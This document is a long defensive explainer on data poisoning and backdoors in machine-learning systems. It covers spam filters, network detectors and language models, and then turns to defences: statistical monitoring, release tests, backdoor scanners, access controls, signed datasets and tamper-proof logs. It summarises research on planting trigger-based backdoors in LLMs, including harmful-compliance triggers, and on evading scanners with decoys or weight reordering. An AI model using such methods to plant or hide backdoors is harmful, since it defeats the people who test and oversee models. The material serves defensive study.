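| Poisoned share | Records needed | Time for the mail provider to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | About 15 minutes |
| 0.1% | 1 million | One day |
| 0.01% | 100 million | 100 days |

These figures are optimistic. At the size shown, the measured shift crosses the threshold only about half the time, and the calculation assumes the team knows the clean mean exactly. If the baseline is another sample of the same size, the team needs twice as many records.

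Equivalently, under these assumptions, poisoned records show up in the mean only if their number exceeds the square root of the dataset's size. In a million messages, that means more than 1,000.

Collecting more data reduces chance variation but not drift. Suppose the feature's mean ordinarily moves by 0.02*s* from one day to the next because customers and spammers change their habits. Poison with *D* = 3*s* moves the mean by 3*es*, which is less than the ordinary drift if *e* is below about 0.7%. An attacker could therefore send the mail provider more than 6,000 poisoned messages a night without exceeding that drift, and collecting more messages would not lower this number.

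The team can improve its chances by choosing features on which the poison differs more. If the number of different words per message has a standard deviation of 200, a dictionary message is about 490 standard deviations above the average, and 1% of such messages moves the mean by almost five standard deviations. But this works only if the team measures the right feature. A harmless message with an odd footer may be average in everything the team measures, in which case *D* is zero and collecting more data doesn't help.

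Splitting the data into groups also helps. A hundred poisoned messages are 0.01% of the nightly million, but if they are all among 10,000 messages in one less common language, they are 1% of that group, and the formula gives a required sample of just 10,000 records. However, splitting the data produces more false alarms. Tracking 200 measures in each of 100 languages means 20,000 comparisons a night, of which about 54 would cross a three-standard-deviation threshold by chance. Small groups also tend to drift more than large ones.

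### Mass reports against Gmail

Gmail's filter has faced attacks large enough to show up in totals. Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview of Google's experience with abuse, that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly report huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google counted at least four large attempts to do this between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The account is good evidence that such attacks happen, but Bursztein does not say how many reports each involved or whether the filter got worse, so it is weak evidence of how well Google's defences worked.

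His main advice on collecting data is to stop a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large part of it. A team can cap the number of examples that each user contributes, or give each further report from the same user less weight. He presents both as options and does not say that Gmail uses them. Suppose that 100 accounts at the mail provider each submit 100 false reports. The filter learns from all 10,000 if there is no limit, but from only 2,000 if each account is capped at 20. If an account's second report instead counts for a half, its third for a third and so on, the 10,000 reports have the same total weight as about 520 full-weight reports.

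An attacker can get around a cap by buying more accounts. With 500 accounts, the attacker gets all 10,000 reports past a cap of 20 per account. Bursztein describes black markets that sell accounts and internet addresses in bulk, and says that usage limits across the industry are a major reason these markets have grown.

People can also use feedback to harm someone other than the operator. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app. Bursztein recommends that teams never penalize anyone based on feedback without first checking that it is authentic and combining it with other evidence. The mail provider, for example, would not block a sender merely because many new accounts reported it on the same afternoon.

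### A fixed number of documents

Totals are least useful against attacks that need few records. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in language models of different sizes. Banerjee and Aarne cite this 250-document experiment, which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran with university researchers.

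The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including some of every size, received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the larger ones had more data. The rest, all of the two smallest sizes, received half or twice as many tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of a real document, then a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

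The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed at every size when only 100 were used.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. By the square-root rule above, 250 poisoned records can go unnoticed in any collection of more than 62,500 records. The largest model's dataset held 260 billion tokens, or at least 260 million documents if they averaged 1,000 tokens or less. As datasets grow, the same attack becomes harder to see in the totals, and a threshold set as a percentage of the data becomes less useful.

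The pattern also held in smaller experiments. In one, the backdoor made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. In another, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. But the dictionary attack and Phantom Transfer both depend on the share of the data that is poisoned.

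Souly and colleagues studied simple backdoors and did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. In its summary of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters. It also notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce bad code or bypass safety rules than ones that produce gibberish.

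Anthropic argues that the result helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into the training data, and someone who can guarantee one page could make it longer. The defender can also inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to the poison. The argument is fair for these documents, since hundreds of random tokens in a row would probably stand out to a filter that checks one document at a time. It applies less to poison that reads like ordinary text.

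### Moving the baseline slowly

A patient attacker can also change what the team regards as normal. Suppose the mail provider compares each day with the average of the previous 60 days, and an attacker raises some measure by 0.05 standard deviations a day. The average lags by about 30 days, so apart from chance variation each new value is only about 1.5 standard deviations above it, half the alert threshold. After 200 days the measure has moved by ten standard deviations. The steady rise also increases the standard deviation inside the window, which loosens the threshold further. A fixed baseline would raise an alert after about 60 days, but it would also raise one if legitimate mail drifted that far.

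*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated slow poisoning of a detector for network attacks. The detector monitored traffic on 54 links of Abilene, a US research network. It used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the four directions in which the traffic varied most, treated variation in those directions as normal, and raised an alarm when the remaining variation was too large. The attacker wanted to flood a target later without setting off the alarm, so he first sent junk traffic along the route the flood would take, mostly when it was already busy. The detector then learned to treat large swings on that route as normal.

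On clean data, the detector missed 4% of flooding attacks. One week of poisoning that added an average of 10% to the traffic on the route raised the miss rate to 24%. In the slow version of the attack, the attacker increased the volume by 5% a week, and after three weeks a flooding attack had a 50% chance of escaping detection. The operator retrained the detector every week after removing any traffic it had flagged, but the previous week's detector had accepted most of the poison, which stayed in the training data and made the next detector more tolerant.

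*ANTIDOTE* (2009), by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, tested the multi-week attack on simulated traffic that did not drift from week to week. It did so because six months of real Abilene data had varied so much that the detector did not work consistently even without an attacker. *ANTIDOTE* argues that steady traffic is the easy case for the defence, so a failure there is strong evidence against the detector. Because the traffic was simulated and steady, the experiment does not show how quickly the attack would work on a real network.

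PCA measures variation with the variance, which a few extreme values can dominate. As a defence, *ANTIDOTE* replaces it with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their own median. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the standard deviation is about 44, while the median absolute deviation is 1. The new detector also sets its alarm threshold from medians. Rubinstein and colleagues report that poisoning had little effect on it, and that it performed about as well as the original when there was no attack. With moderate amounts of junk traffic, the original detector came close to guessing at random.

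Medians resist a minority of extreme values, but help less when the attacker supplies most of the data on some point. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives limits for a simpler detector, which measures distance from a continually updated average. An attacker with full control over the incoming data can move that average effectively. If outside constraints limit the attacker, for example to a small part of the traffic, the operator can make the attack arbitrarily difficult. The share of the data one party can supply to a live system therefore matters as much as the formula for the baseline.

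### One computer among 247

*How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (2020), by Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal of the security company F-Secure, studies how much a single contributor can affect a model in one update. The researchers attacked a detector that learns which programs normally start which others. Word processors and command prompts are both common, for example, but when one starts the other, it is often a sign of a malicious attachment. Each computer sends its daily counts to a server, which adds them up and assigns every pair of programs to a category from 1 (normal) to 90 (most suspicious).

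The test used real data from 247 computers, which together reported about 22.5 million program starts in one day. The average computer reported about 91,000, but one reported 5.6 million. The attacker controlled one computer and wanted a suspicious pair to look normal. He could do this in two main ways:

- **Reporting the pair more often than it occurred.** With 20% added to the calculated number as a safety margin, this always worked. If one of the two programs was fairly uncommon, a few hundred or a few thousand false reports were enough.
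- **Reporting many other rare pairs.** This shifted the thresholds between categories, so that the attacker's pair looked less unusual by comparison. In one test, 9,047 false reports moved a pair from category 50 to category 30. In another, 345,466 moved a pair from 40 to 10.

(The attacker could also report negative counts, but a simple check on the format of the data stops that.)

The 9,047 reports were 0.04% of the total, and the change they caused in the model looked like ordinary drift. The 345,466 reports were 1.5% of the total, and Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that an automatic check on how the thresholds change at each retraining would catch them. But the attacker could make even 345,466 reports look normal for one contributor by taking over the computer that already reported millions of starts a day.

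One remedy they suggested is for the server to compare each computer's report with its earlier ones. On a computer with about 93,000 normal starts, this exposed an attack with 13,683 false reports but not one with a few hundred. Another is to convert each computer's counts into shares, a form of contributor cap that gives every computer equal weight.

*A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021) reports F-Secure's follow-up tests with 3,149 daily submissions. Giving every computer equal weight did not stop either attack, because a rare pair needs so few reports that even a small share is enough. Taking the median count instead of the sum stopped a single attacker who inflated the target pair. But at most five honest computers had reported any of the target pairs, so five attackers working together defeated the median in almost every case,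 and ten defeated it every time. The median also changed the categories of many honest pairs, which damaged the detector even without an attack.

F-Secure had more success with an anomaly detector for the submissions themselves. The detector describes each submission by 18 numbers, such as the share of program starts in each suspicious category and the largest single count in that category. It fits an ellipse-shaped boundary around normal submissions and flags those outside. It caught all 1,000 poisoned submissions for each of five target pairs. It also worked when 5 to 50 attackers divided the false reports among themselves, though it missed one poisoned submission in one test.

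In the tests of inflated counts, the detector flagged roughly 175 clean submissions along with the 1,000 poisoned ones, a precision of about 85%. If only one submission had been poisoned instead of 1,000, its precision would have been below 1%. F-Secure therefore used a much stricter setting in a live trial. Over three months, the detector flagged between 0.05% and 0.2% of more than 40,000 submissions a day, about 40 on average. Staff examined 20 computers that had triggered repeated alerts. Most had done so for innocent reasons, such as server maintenance or newly installed software, but one was malfunctioning and three were running malicious programs for security tests or malware analysis.

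No poisoning took place during the trial, so it measured only the burden of false alerts. The perfect detection rates came from the looser setting and may not carry over to the strict one. The alert rate did stay low for three months, even though F-Secure trained the detector on seven days of submissions and then left it unchanged while retraining the main model every day. Where such a fixed baseline works, an attacker cannot shift it by poisoning later data, though he could have poisoned the original seven days.

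### Rules learned from live traffic

A new system has no trusted history to use as a baseline. *WAPP*, the 2026 study of self-learning web firewalls, examines this case. The firewall learns from requests to a website what people normally enter in each field, such as which characters appear in a username. It then blocks everything else. If some of these requests are malicious, the firewall learns to accept the characters they contain.

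The firewall learned a rule for a test application's username field from about 1,000 requests. With no poisoned requests, the rule blocked all ten attack strings in the test. With 0.2% poisoned, or about two requests, it let through 17% of the attack strings on average. It let through half at 0.5% and all of them at 1%. In a pilot test on a similar field, poisoned rules blocked no legitimate users, so user complaints would not have revealed the problem.

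The researchers then tested seven filters on a dataset with 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned requests. They scored each setup by combining the share of attacks that got through with the share of rules that accepted at least one attack. A score of 100% would mean no attack got through.

| Filter | Resilience to poisoning |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| At most 30 requests from one internet address | 53% |
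| At least 50 different addresses | 57% |
| At least 50 requests | 57% |
| Requests spread over at least 12 hours | 57% |
| No requests flagged by the existing firewall | 73% |
| Only requests that the website answered successfully | 73% |
| Only special characters found in at least 90% of values | 74% |
| All seven together | 90% |

An older method of profiling web requests scored 62%. The cap per address contributed nothing, alone or in combination, so the designers leave it off by default. The 90% rule for characters contributed most. It also withstood an attacker who spread requests over 60 addresses and more than 12 hours to pass the other filters, because the attacker could get the chosen character into at most half of the values.

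The 90% rule also makes the firewall block many legitimate entries. With the default filters, no attack string got through the username field even at 10% poison, but the firewall blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames. It also blocked every legitimate entry in a free-text comment field, since few punctuation marks appear in 90% of comments. In a separate test, lowering the requirement to 10% let all 43 legitimate usernames through and still blocked all 13 real attacks. But an attacker would then need to supply only a tenth of the values to get a new character accepted.

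These tests all used trial applications and a single learning period, so they do not show how the filters would perform as data changes slowly over months. The researchers list drift as future work. For fields with a narrow format, such as a page number, the firewall can enforce a strict rule with little disruption to users. For usernames and comments, *WAPP* recommends testing each learned rule on a representative sample of legitimate entries before the firewall enforces it.

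## Testing a retrained model before release

If poisoned data gets past the record filters and the checks on daily totals, the new model is trained on it, but the team can still keep that model out of service. A release test is a check that a retrained model must pass before it replaces the current one. If tonight's retrained mail filter fails, the mail provider keeps last night's version running while staff look for the cause. Bursztein recommends four release tests.

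| Test | What the team does | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted examples ("golden dataset") | Runs the new model on a fixed set of known attacks and normal content | A general loss of accuracy, or failure on attacks the old model caught | The set ages and covers only what staff thought to include |
| Replay of past data ("backtesting") | Runs both models on earlier traffic | Changed verdicts on a larger and more varied sample | Past data may contain poison, and lacks triggers nobody has used yet |
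| Silent run on live traffic ("dark launch") | Gives both models the same messages but acts only on the old model's verdicts | Changed verdicts on today's mail, at no risk to customers | Nobody knows the correct verdicts yet |
| Release to a small group ("A/B test") | Lets the new model decide for, say, 1% of customers | Effects on people, such as more rescued messages | Those customers bear any harm, and rare targets may not appear |

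All four tests would expose the dictionary attack, but targeted poisoning can get past them. Suppose a poisoned filter blocks all 300 messages that one company sends to the provider's customers each day. If the trusted set contains none of that company's mail, the filter passes. In a release to 1% of customers, only about three of the 300 messages reach the new filter, and perhaps nobody complains. A silent run covers all 300, but if the old and new filters disagree on 0.1% of 20 million daily messages, the 300 are hidden among 20,000 disagreements. Staff could find them by sorting the disagreements by sender, because every message from that company would have changed from legitimate to spam. Sorting would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger the attacker has not used yet, because the two filters can agree on all mail that lacks the trigger.

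### How Kaspersky poisoned its own mail filter

*How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published on Kaspersky's Securelist site, describes an older experiment in which the security company attacked its own DeepQuarantine. This neural network holds back suspicious mail until the company's main spam filter has new rules and can scan it again. DeepQuarantine uses only technical headers: their order, the message's ID and the name of the mail program. It is trained on customers' mail, labeled with the verdicts the main filter gives during normal operation.

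The imagined attack resembles the contractor's scheme against SpamBayes, but the attacker imitates headers instead of words. The attacker fills messages with blatant advertising or known phishing links, gives them headers in the style of a rival company's, and sends them to Kaspersky's customers. The main filter correctly labels the messages as spam, and DeepQuarantine learns to quarantine the rival's mail.

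Kaspersky's researchers added such records to clean training and test data. The poisoned shares were most likely 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%, with a clean model for comparison. The article first gives them as "0.1, 1.5 and 10%", but its results refer to 1% and 5%, and each chart of the model's confidence has five panels.

| Attack | Poison needed | Precision and recall | Kaspersky's own statistical test |
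|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's domain in a random message ID | About 5% | Almost unchanged | Detected |
| The same, with the release date as a trigger | 0.1% | Almost unchanged | Detected |
| The same, with a date one year later as a trigger | Not visible in testing at any level | No sign of the attack | Not detected |

Precision here is the share of the model's spam labels that are correct, and recall is the share of spam that it catches. Neither reveals much about how the model treats one company whose mail is a tiny part of the total. The test data also contained the same share of poison as the training data, as it would if both came from the same pipeline. A model that had learned the poison therefore scored higher for labeling the poisoned test messages as spam. A trusted test set from a separate source would prevent this, but it would expose the attack only if it included the rival's real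 mail.

If Kaspersky trains on 100 million messages, the plain attack requires 5% of them, or 5 million. According to Securelist, the company's monitoring would probably detect that many. With the date trigger, 100,000 messages are enough.

The researchers also hid parts of the headers one at a time to see which ones affected the verdict. With the date trigger at 1% poison, the model relied mostly on the timestamp in the message ID and began quarantining more mail from other companies whose IDs start with a timestamp. An attacker who uses more poison than necessary may therefore cause side effects that customers notice.

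The delayed version is the most dangerous of the three because its trigger is next year's date. No current message carries that date, so the model behaves normally in both a silent run and a release to a small group.

### Measuring the change between two models

Precision and recall had failed, so the researchers compared the full range of scores that the old and new models gave to mail. They first tried standard statistical tests. On large samples, the tests found significant differences even between two models trained on clean data. On small samples, the tests often found none, because the sample might not include the targeted messages.

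The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common way to compare two distributions, illustrates both problems. For each possible score, it compares the share of each model's messages that fall below that score, and it uses the largest gap. With a million messages from each model, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is significant at the usual 5% level, and ordinary retraining can easily cause a gap that large. With a thousand messages from each, the gap must be about 6 points to be significant. If the rival sends 0.05% of all mail, 61% of samples of a thousand messages contain none of its mail.

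Kaspersky chose the Wasserstein distance instead. In its simplest form it is

*W* = ∫ |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)| d*x*

where *F*(*x*) and *G*(*x*) are the shares of messages that the old and new models score at or below *x*. The result equals the average distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. For two samples of equal size, the team sorts both lists of scores, pairs them in order and averages the differences.

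Suppose the team scores 1,000 legitimate messages from 0 (clean) to 1 (spam), and the scores of five messages from the rival rise from 0.1 to 0.9 while the rest stay the same. The Wasserstein distance is 5 × 0.8 / 1,000 = 0.004. If the five had risen only to 0.2, it would be 0.0005. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap is 0.005 in both cases. The Wasserstein distance gives more weight to a few messages that move a long way. The researchers expected poisoning to appear this way, as a small hump of legitimate mail near the spam end of the scale.

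The team also needs to know how large a distance is normal. Kaspersky estimated this by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from existing data:

1. Take models trained on clean data from different periods.
2. Repeatedly sample their predictions on legitimate mail and compute the distances between them.
3. Treat these distances as the null distribution, the range that ordinary retraining produces without an attack.
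4. Compute the distance between the current model and the new one, and raise an alert if it is larger than nearly all distances in the null distribution.

This solves the problem with large samples because it compares the shift with ordinary change instead of no change. If ordinary distances almost never exceed 0.003, the 0.004 shift described above raises an alert. A team that retrains nightly and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile can expect three or four false alerts a year.

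The method found significant changes in all the poisoned models except the one with the delayed backdoor, and none in the normal models. This is good evidence that comparing whole distributions can reveal poisoning that accuracy figures miss. Securelist gives no false positive rate, however, so the result is weaker evidence of how the test would perform in daily use. The null distribution also depends on the earlier models being clean, so slow poisoning could widen it, as it can a rolling baseline.

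For delayed backdoors, Securelist recommends a detailed audit of the training data. A team could also replay old mail with future dates, but it would first have to guess that the trigger was a date.

### Scanners for language models

A scanner searches a finished model for a backdoor without waiting for someone to use the trigger. Most recent scanners are for language models that generate text. They would not work on DeepQuarantine, but the mail provider could use them if it fine-tuned a language model to answer customers' questions.

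The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes two main approaches to detecting trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast, but works best on small models and when clean models are available for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, though it takes much more computing. Detecting trojans in large language models remained an unsolved problem, because these models accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

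*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) looks for the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. Suppose a poisoned model always answers a trigger with "Click this link for more information". Training has linked these words so strongly that "Click" alone makes the rest likely, even without the trigger. The scanner adds each token in the model's vocabulary to 20 clean prompts and follows the most likely continuation. It flags the model if the average probability along any continuation exceeds 0.9.

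BAIT needs only the probabilities of the model's next words, so it can scan some models through a paid interface. It flagged three OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. On 122 open models, average precision was 0.979 and average recall 0.988. The detailed results imply one missed backdoor and one false alarm. An attacker who knows the method can weaken the link between the words of the backdoor's response by scattering pieces of it through harmless answers. When 20% of the training examples were poisoned and another 20% were these decoys, the backdoor worked 91% of the time and BAIT's score fell to 0.89, just below the detection threshold. Few outsiders could supply 40% of a training set, but a supplier of fine-tuning data could.

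Microsoft researchers took another route. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that poisoned models memorise their poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, with 510 different settings for choosing words. The output often includes poisoned examples, with the trigger.
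2. It collects strings that recur in the output.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores them on three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt gives the piece little weight in the model's attention mechanism, the answer becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

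The scanner often doesn't need an exact match, because part of a trigger can set off the backdoor. It detected 36 of 41 backdoored models that gave a fixed response and five of six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but that sample is so small that the false positive rate could be as high as about 21%. In a public collection where one model in a thousand is poisoned, even a 2% false positive rate would produce more than 20 false alerts for every real one.

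Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two competing scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on their fixed-response models. ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt, and it requires knowing the attacker's goal.

| Poisoned model | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
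| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's rates are well below the 0.988 recall its designers measured. The developers of a rival scanner made the comparison, but it suggests that a detection rate measured on one collection of poisoned models may not hold for another.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that its scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers inserted to identify a model (fingerprinting). For insecure code, the scanner's last step counted security flaws in the output, so the researchers had to know what sort of harm to measure.

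### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A team that fine-tunes its own model usually still has the version it started from. Several scanners from late 2026 use this advantage.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original weights from the new ones and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Fine-tuning without a backdoor also amplifies some tokens, so the method compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean fine-tuned models. The token that stands out most is the candidate trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

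The top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. An early version flagged two of six clean models when the suspect and clean models had different training settings. Correcting for the overall size of the weight changes eliminated these false positives. But when the attacker added the detector's score to the training objective as a penalty, the method found none of eight triggers, and the backdoors still worked every time. The task was artificial and the models had well under a billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the models companies now deploy.

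Other methods compare what the two models do. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested comparisons of weights, internal activations and output probabilities on the same backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model. Each method produced ranked lists of words meant to describe the hidden behaviour. The best method, which compared weights, put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

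An attacker could counter each approach with little effort. Training the model to match the original on clean inputs hid the backdoor from the activation and output methods. Reordering the model's internal units, which leaves its answers the same, hid it from the weight methods. None of the methods withstood both. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in these controls, so a team that compares a new model only with the old one can mistake harmless training for a backdoor.

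*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a test that doesn't require the exact original model. The tester trains a public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two models still differ. One test backdoor was triggered by obsessive love of Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above normal, and related prompts without it scored 3.7. A team that doesn't know the trigger must rely mainly on the weaker signal from related prompts, so its test prompts must come close to the trigger's subject. An attacker who trained the suspect model to resemble the public one could not hide the backdoor without weakening it.

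Haselhorst and colleagues also used the same backdoors to test Microsoft's assumption about memorisation. They found only weak evidence that a model with a context-dependent trigger had memorised its poisoned examples.

### Knowing what to look for

Scanners that assume nothing about the attacker's goal can flag harmless behaviour. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives the example of a model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:". This technically resembles a backdoor, but nobody would want an alert about it. The *TrojAI Final Report* describes a related problem, "natural" trojans, in which a model learns a false shortcut, such as linking cows with grass, from clean data. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut, but its presence does not prove that anyone poisoned the data.

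*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that the defender knows which behaviour to fear and has the model's weights, but no clean version. The researchers built about 800 poisoned models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their simplest scan adds about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to test prompts and ranks the tokens by how often they produce the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. This figure is optimistic because the researchers included the trigger in the list and tested every candidate in the position used in training. Methods that searched for a trigger by optimisation never found it. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

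Jailbreaks also caused problems for the simple scan. In one model trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the verdict, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Measuring how strongly each token suppresses the model's normal refusal mechanism as well removed most of these false candidates.

A smaller experiment shows how a team could use a list of suspicious phrases as a release test. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tried such a list on six small add-ons to a language model, trained with between 0 and 50 poisoned examples. With zero or five poisoned examples, no phrase set off the bad behaviour more than 2% of the time. The strongest phrase set it off 28% of the time with 15 examples, 53% with 20, and every time with 25 or more. The list included the real trigger, but several other phrases also worked at the highest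 poisoning levels, so a close guess at the trigger might be enough to reveal the backdoor.

Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal workings when they already knew the bad behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. One of the attacks in *ToxScreen* has no trigger phrase. Instead, the model becomes negative whenever a conversation concerns Elon Musk. A search through tokens cannot find this trigger, and the questioning audits of Phantom Transfer were similarly weak against a backdoor with an unknown trigger. A team could catch the Musk backdoor with an ordinary set of trusted questions about public figures, if they included Musk.

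## Limiting and watching the people who can change training data

An engineer at the mail provider knows how the record filters work, what the alert thresholds are and which messages are in the trusted test set, so she can write poison that passes all three. If her account can also edit the test set or deploy a model file, she can skip the tests. Controls on people and accounts reduce this advantage by limiting what each can change and recording what each did.

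Most of these controls are ordinary computer security measures. In May 2025 the NSA and its partner agencies described how to apply several of them to training data. In 2026 Banerjee and Aarne added more detailed advice for companies that build the most advanced models. They noted that nobody had yet written a framework with security levels for protecting models against tampering, and they asked NIST to draft a voluntary one.

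### Narrow rights and separate duties

Least privilege means that each account can do only what its holder's job requires. A contractor who settles disputed spam reports can label the messages assigned to her, but she cannot edit old labels, read the filtering rules or start a training run. If she handles 500 messages a day, she can corrupt at most 500 labels a day, or 0.05% of the nightly data. The same limit applies to anyone who steals her password. However, 500 wrong labels a day, all on one company's mail, could still be enough to get that company blocked.

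Read access matters too, and Banerjee and Aarne want companies to keep their data filters confidential. They suggest giving different filtering stages to different teams, so that few people understand the whole system. They concede that this slows work down, may produce worse filters, and concentrates power in the few people who understand all of it.

Separation of duties means that different people prepare the data, train the model and release it. At the mail provider, the training program would use an account that can read the approved dataset but not write to it. The release system would accept models only from that program, and the engineers who train them could not edit the trusted test set. These controls would stop an engineer from changing some labels, training a model on them and putting it into service before anyone tests it. Someone who prepares data could still plant a backdoor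 that survives training and testing by honest colleagues.

An insider could also replace an approved model with a poisoned one instead of changing the training data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly checking that the deployed model is identical to the approved file to guard against this. This check is much harder during training because the model's parameters change at every step, so there is no fixed version to compare them with.

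### Approval by a second person

Under a two-person rule, a change takes effect only after someone other than its author approves it. Banerjee and Aarne want this rule for changes to datasets, updates to data filters and the release of models. The rule stops an insider acting alone or an attacker who has stolen one password. Two insiders working together can get past it, and so can one insider whose colleague approves requests without reading them.

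Nobody can read a million records a night, so the mail provider would have to apply the rule to actions, such as adding a data supplier, changing a filtering rule or editing old labels in bulk. A reviewer can easily question a request to relabel 8,000 messages from one company, but not a request to add 250 ordinary-looking documents. The Phantom Transfer examples looked harmless even to the researchers who made them.

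The software also has to enforce the rule. If an administrator can switch it off or a manager can order an exception, it does not bind the people who could do the most damage. Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives because executives often have the authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence any internal review. Junior researchers pose a different risk because they work directly on the data and training code and attract less attention. The provider could allow emergency overrides but require two people for each one and notify someone outside their team.

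### Hashes and signatures on datasets

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single label among a million records produces a completely different code, and with a sound method nobody can practically construct a second file that has the same one. A digital signature ties the hash to a person. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. At the mail provider, the procedure could work like this:

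1. After the night's records have passed the filters, a program computes the hash of the whole dataset.
2. The employee responsible for the data signs the hash.
3. Just before training, the training program computes the hash again and checks the signature.
4. If the hash or the signature does not match, the program stops.

The NSA's advice for a failed check is to abort the training run and audit the entire database for changes.

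This procedure stops a database administrator who changes labels after a colleague has approved them, because he cannot forge the signature without the secret key. A hash without a signature might not stop him, because someone who can edit the records can often replace the stored hash too.

A signature proves which key signed the data and that nobody has changed the data since, but not that the data is sound. If spammers had already poisoned the customers' reports when they arrived, the signature only proves that the poisoned version is unchanged. The employee who signs can also add poison first, although the signature then links him to it. That link is not proof that he signed, because a thief who has his key can sign too.

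Because data also changes for legitimate reasons, the NSA recommends that the curator sign the original version and that anyone who later changes it sign the revision. When someone resizes a picture, for example, the database should store the result as a new entry and record the change. The agencies also recommend signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

Hashes can also stop an outsider who buys expired domains to swap the pictures in a web-based image collection. If the curator publishes a hash for each picture, people who download the collection can discard every picture that no longer matches its hash, but they also lose pictures that a website has harmlessly compressed or cropped. Text and images gathered by crawling the web have no trusted original to hash. The NSA suggests accepting such an item, for example a picture with its caption, only if it appears on many different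 websites, so that an attacker would have to poison all of them.

A buyer can also ask a supplier to certify that a dataset contains no known compromised data, and the NSA says buyers should strongly consider doing so. The certificate makes the supplier accountable, but it covers only problems the supplier knows about.

### Logs that staff cannot alter

An ordinary log file is weak evidence against an administrator who can edit it. The NSA therefore recommends recording data changes in an append-only ledger, where people can add entries but cannot change or delete them.

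One way to build such a ledger is to include in each entry the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 500 records that an employee changed 8,000 labels. If he later edits that entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. To hide the edit, he must rewrite entry 501, then entry 502, and so on to the end. If another department keeps a copy of the latest hash, it can detect even a complete rewrite. Banerjee and Aarne also mention drives that physically allow data to be written only once.

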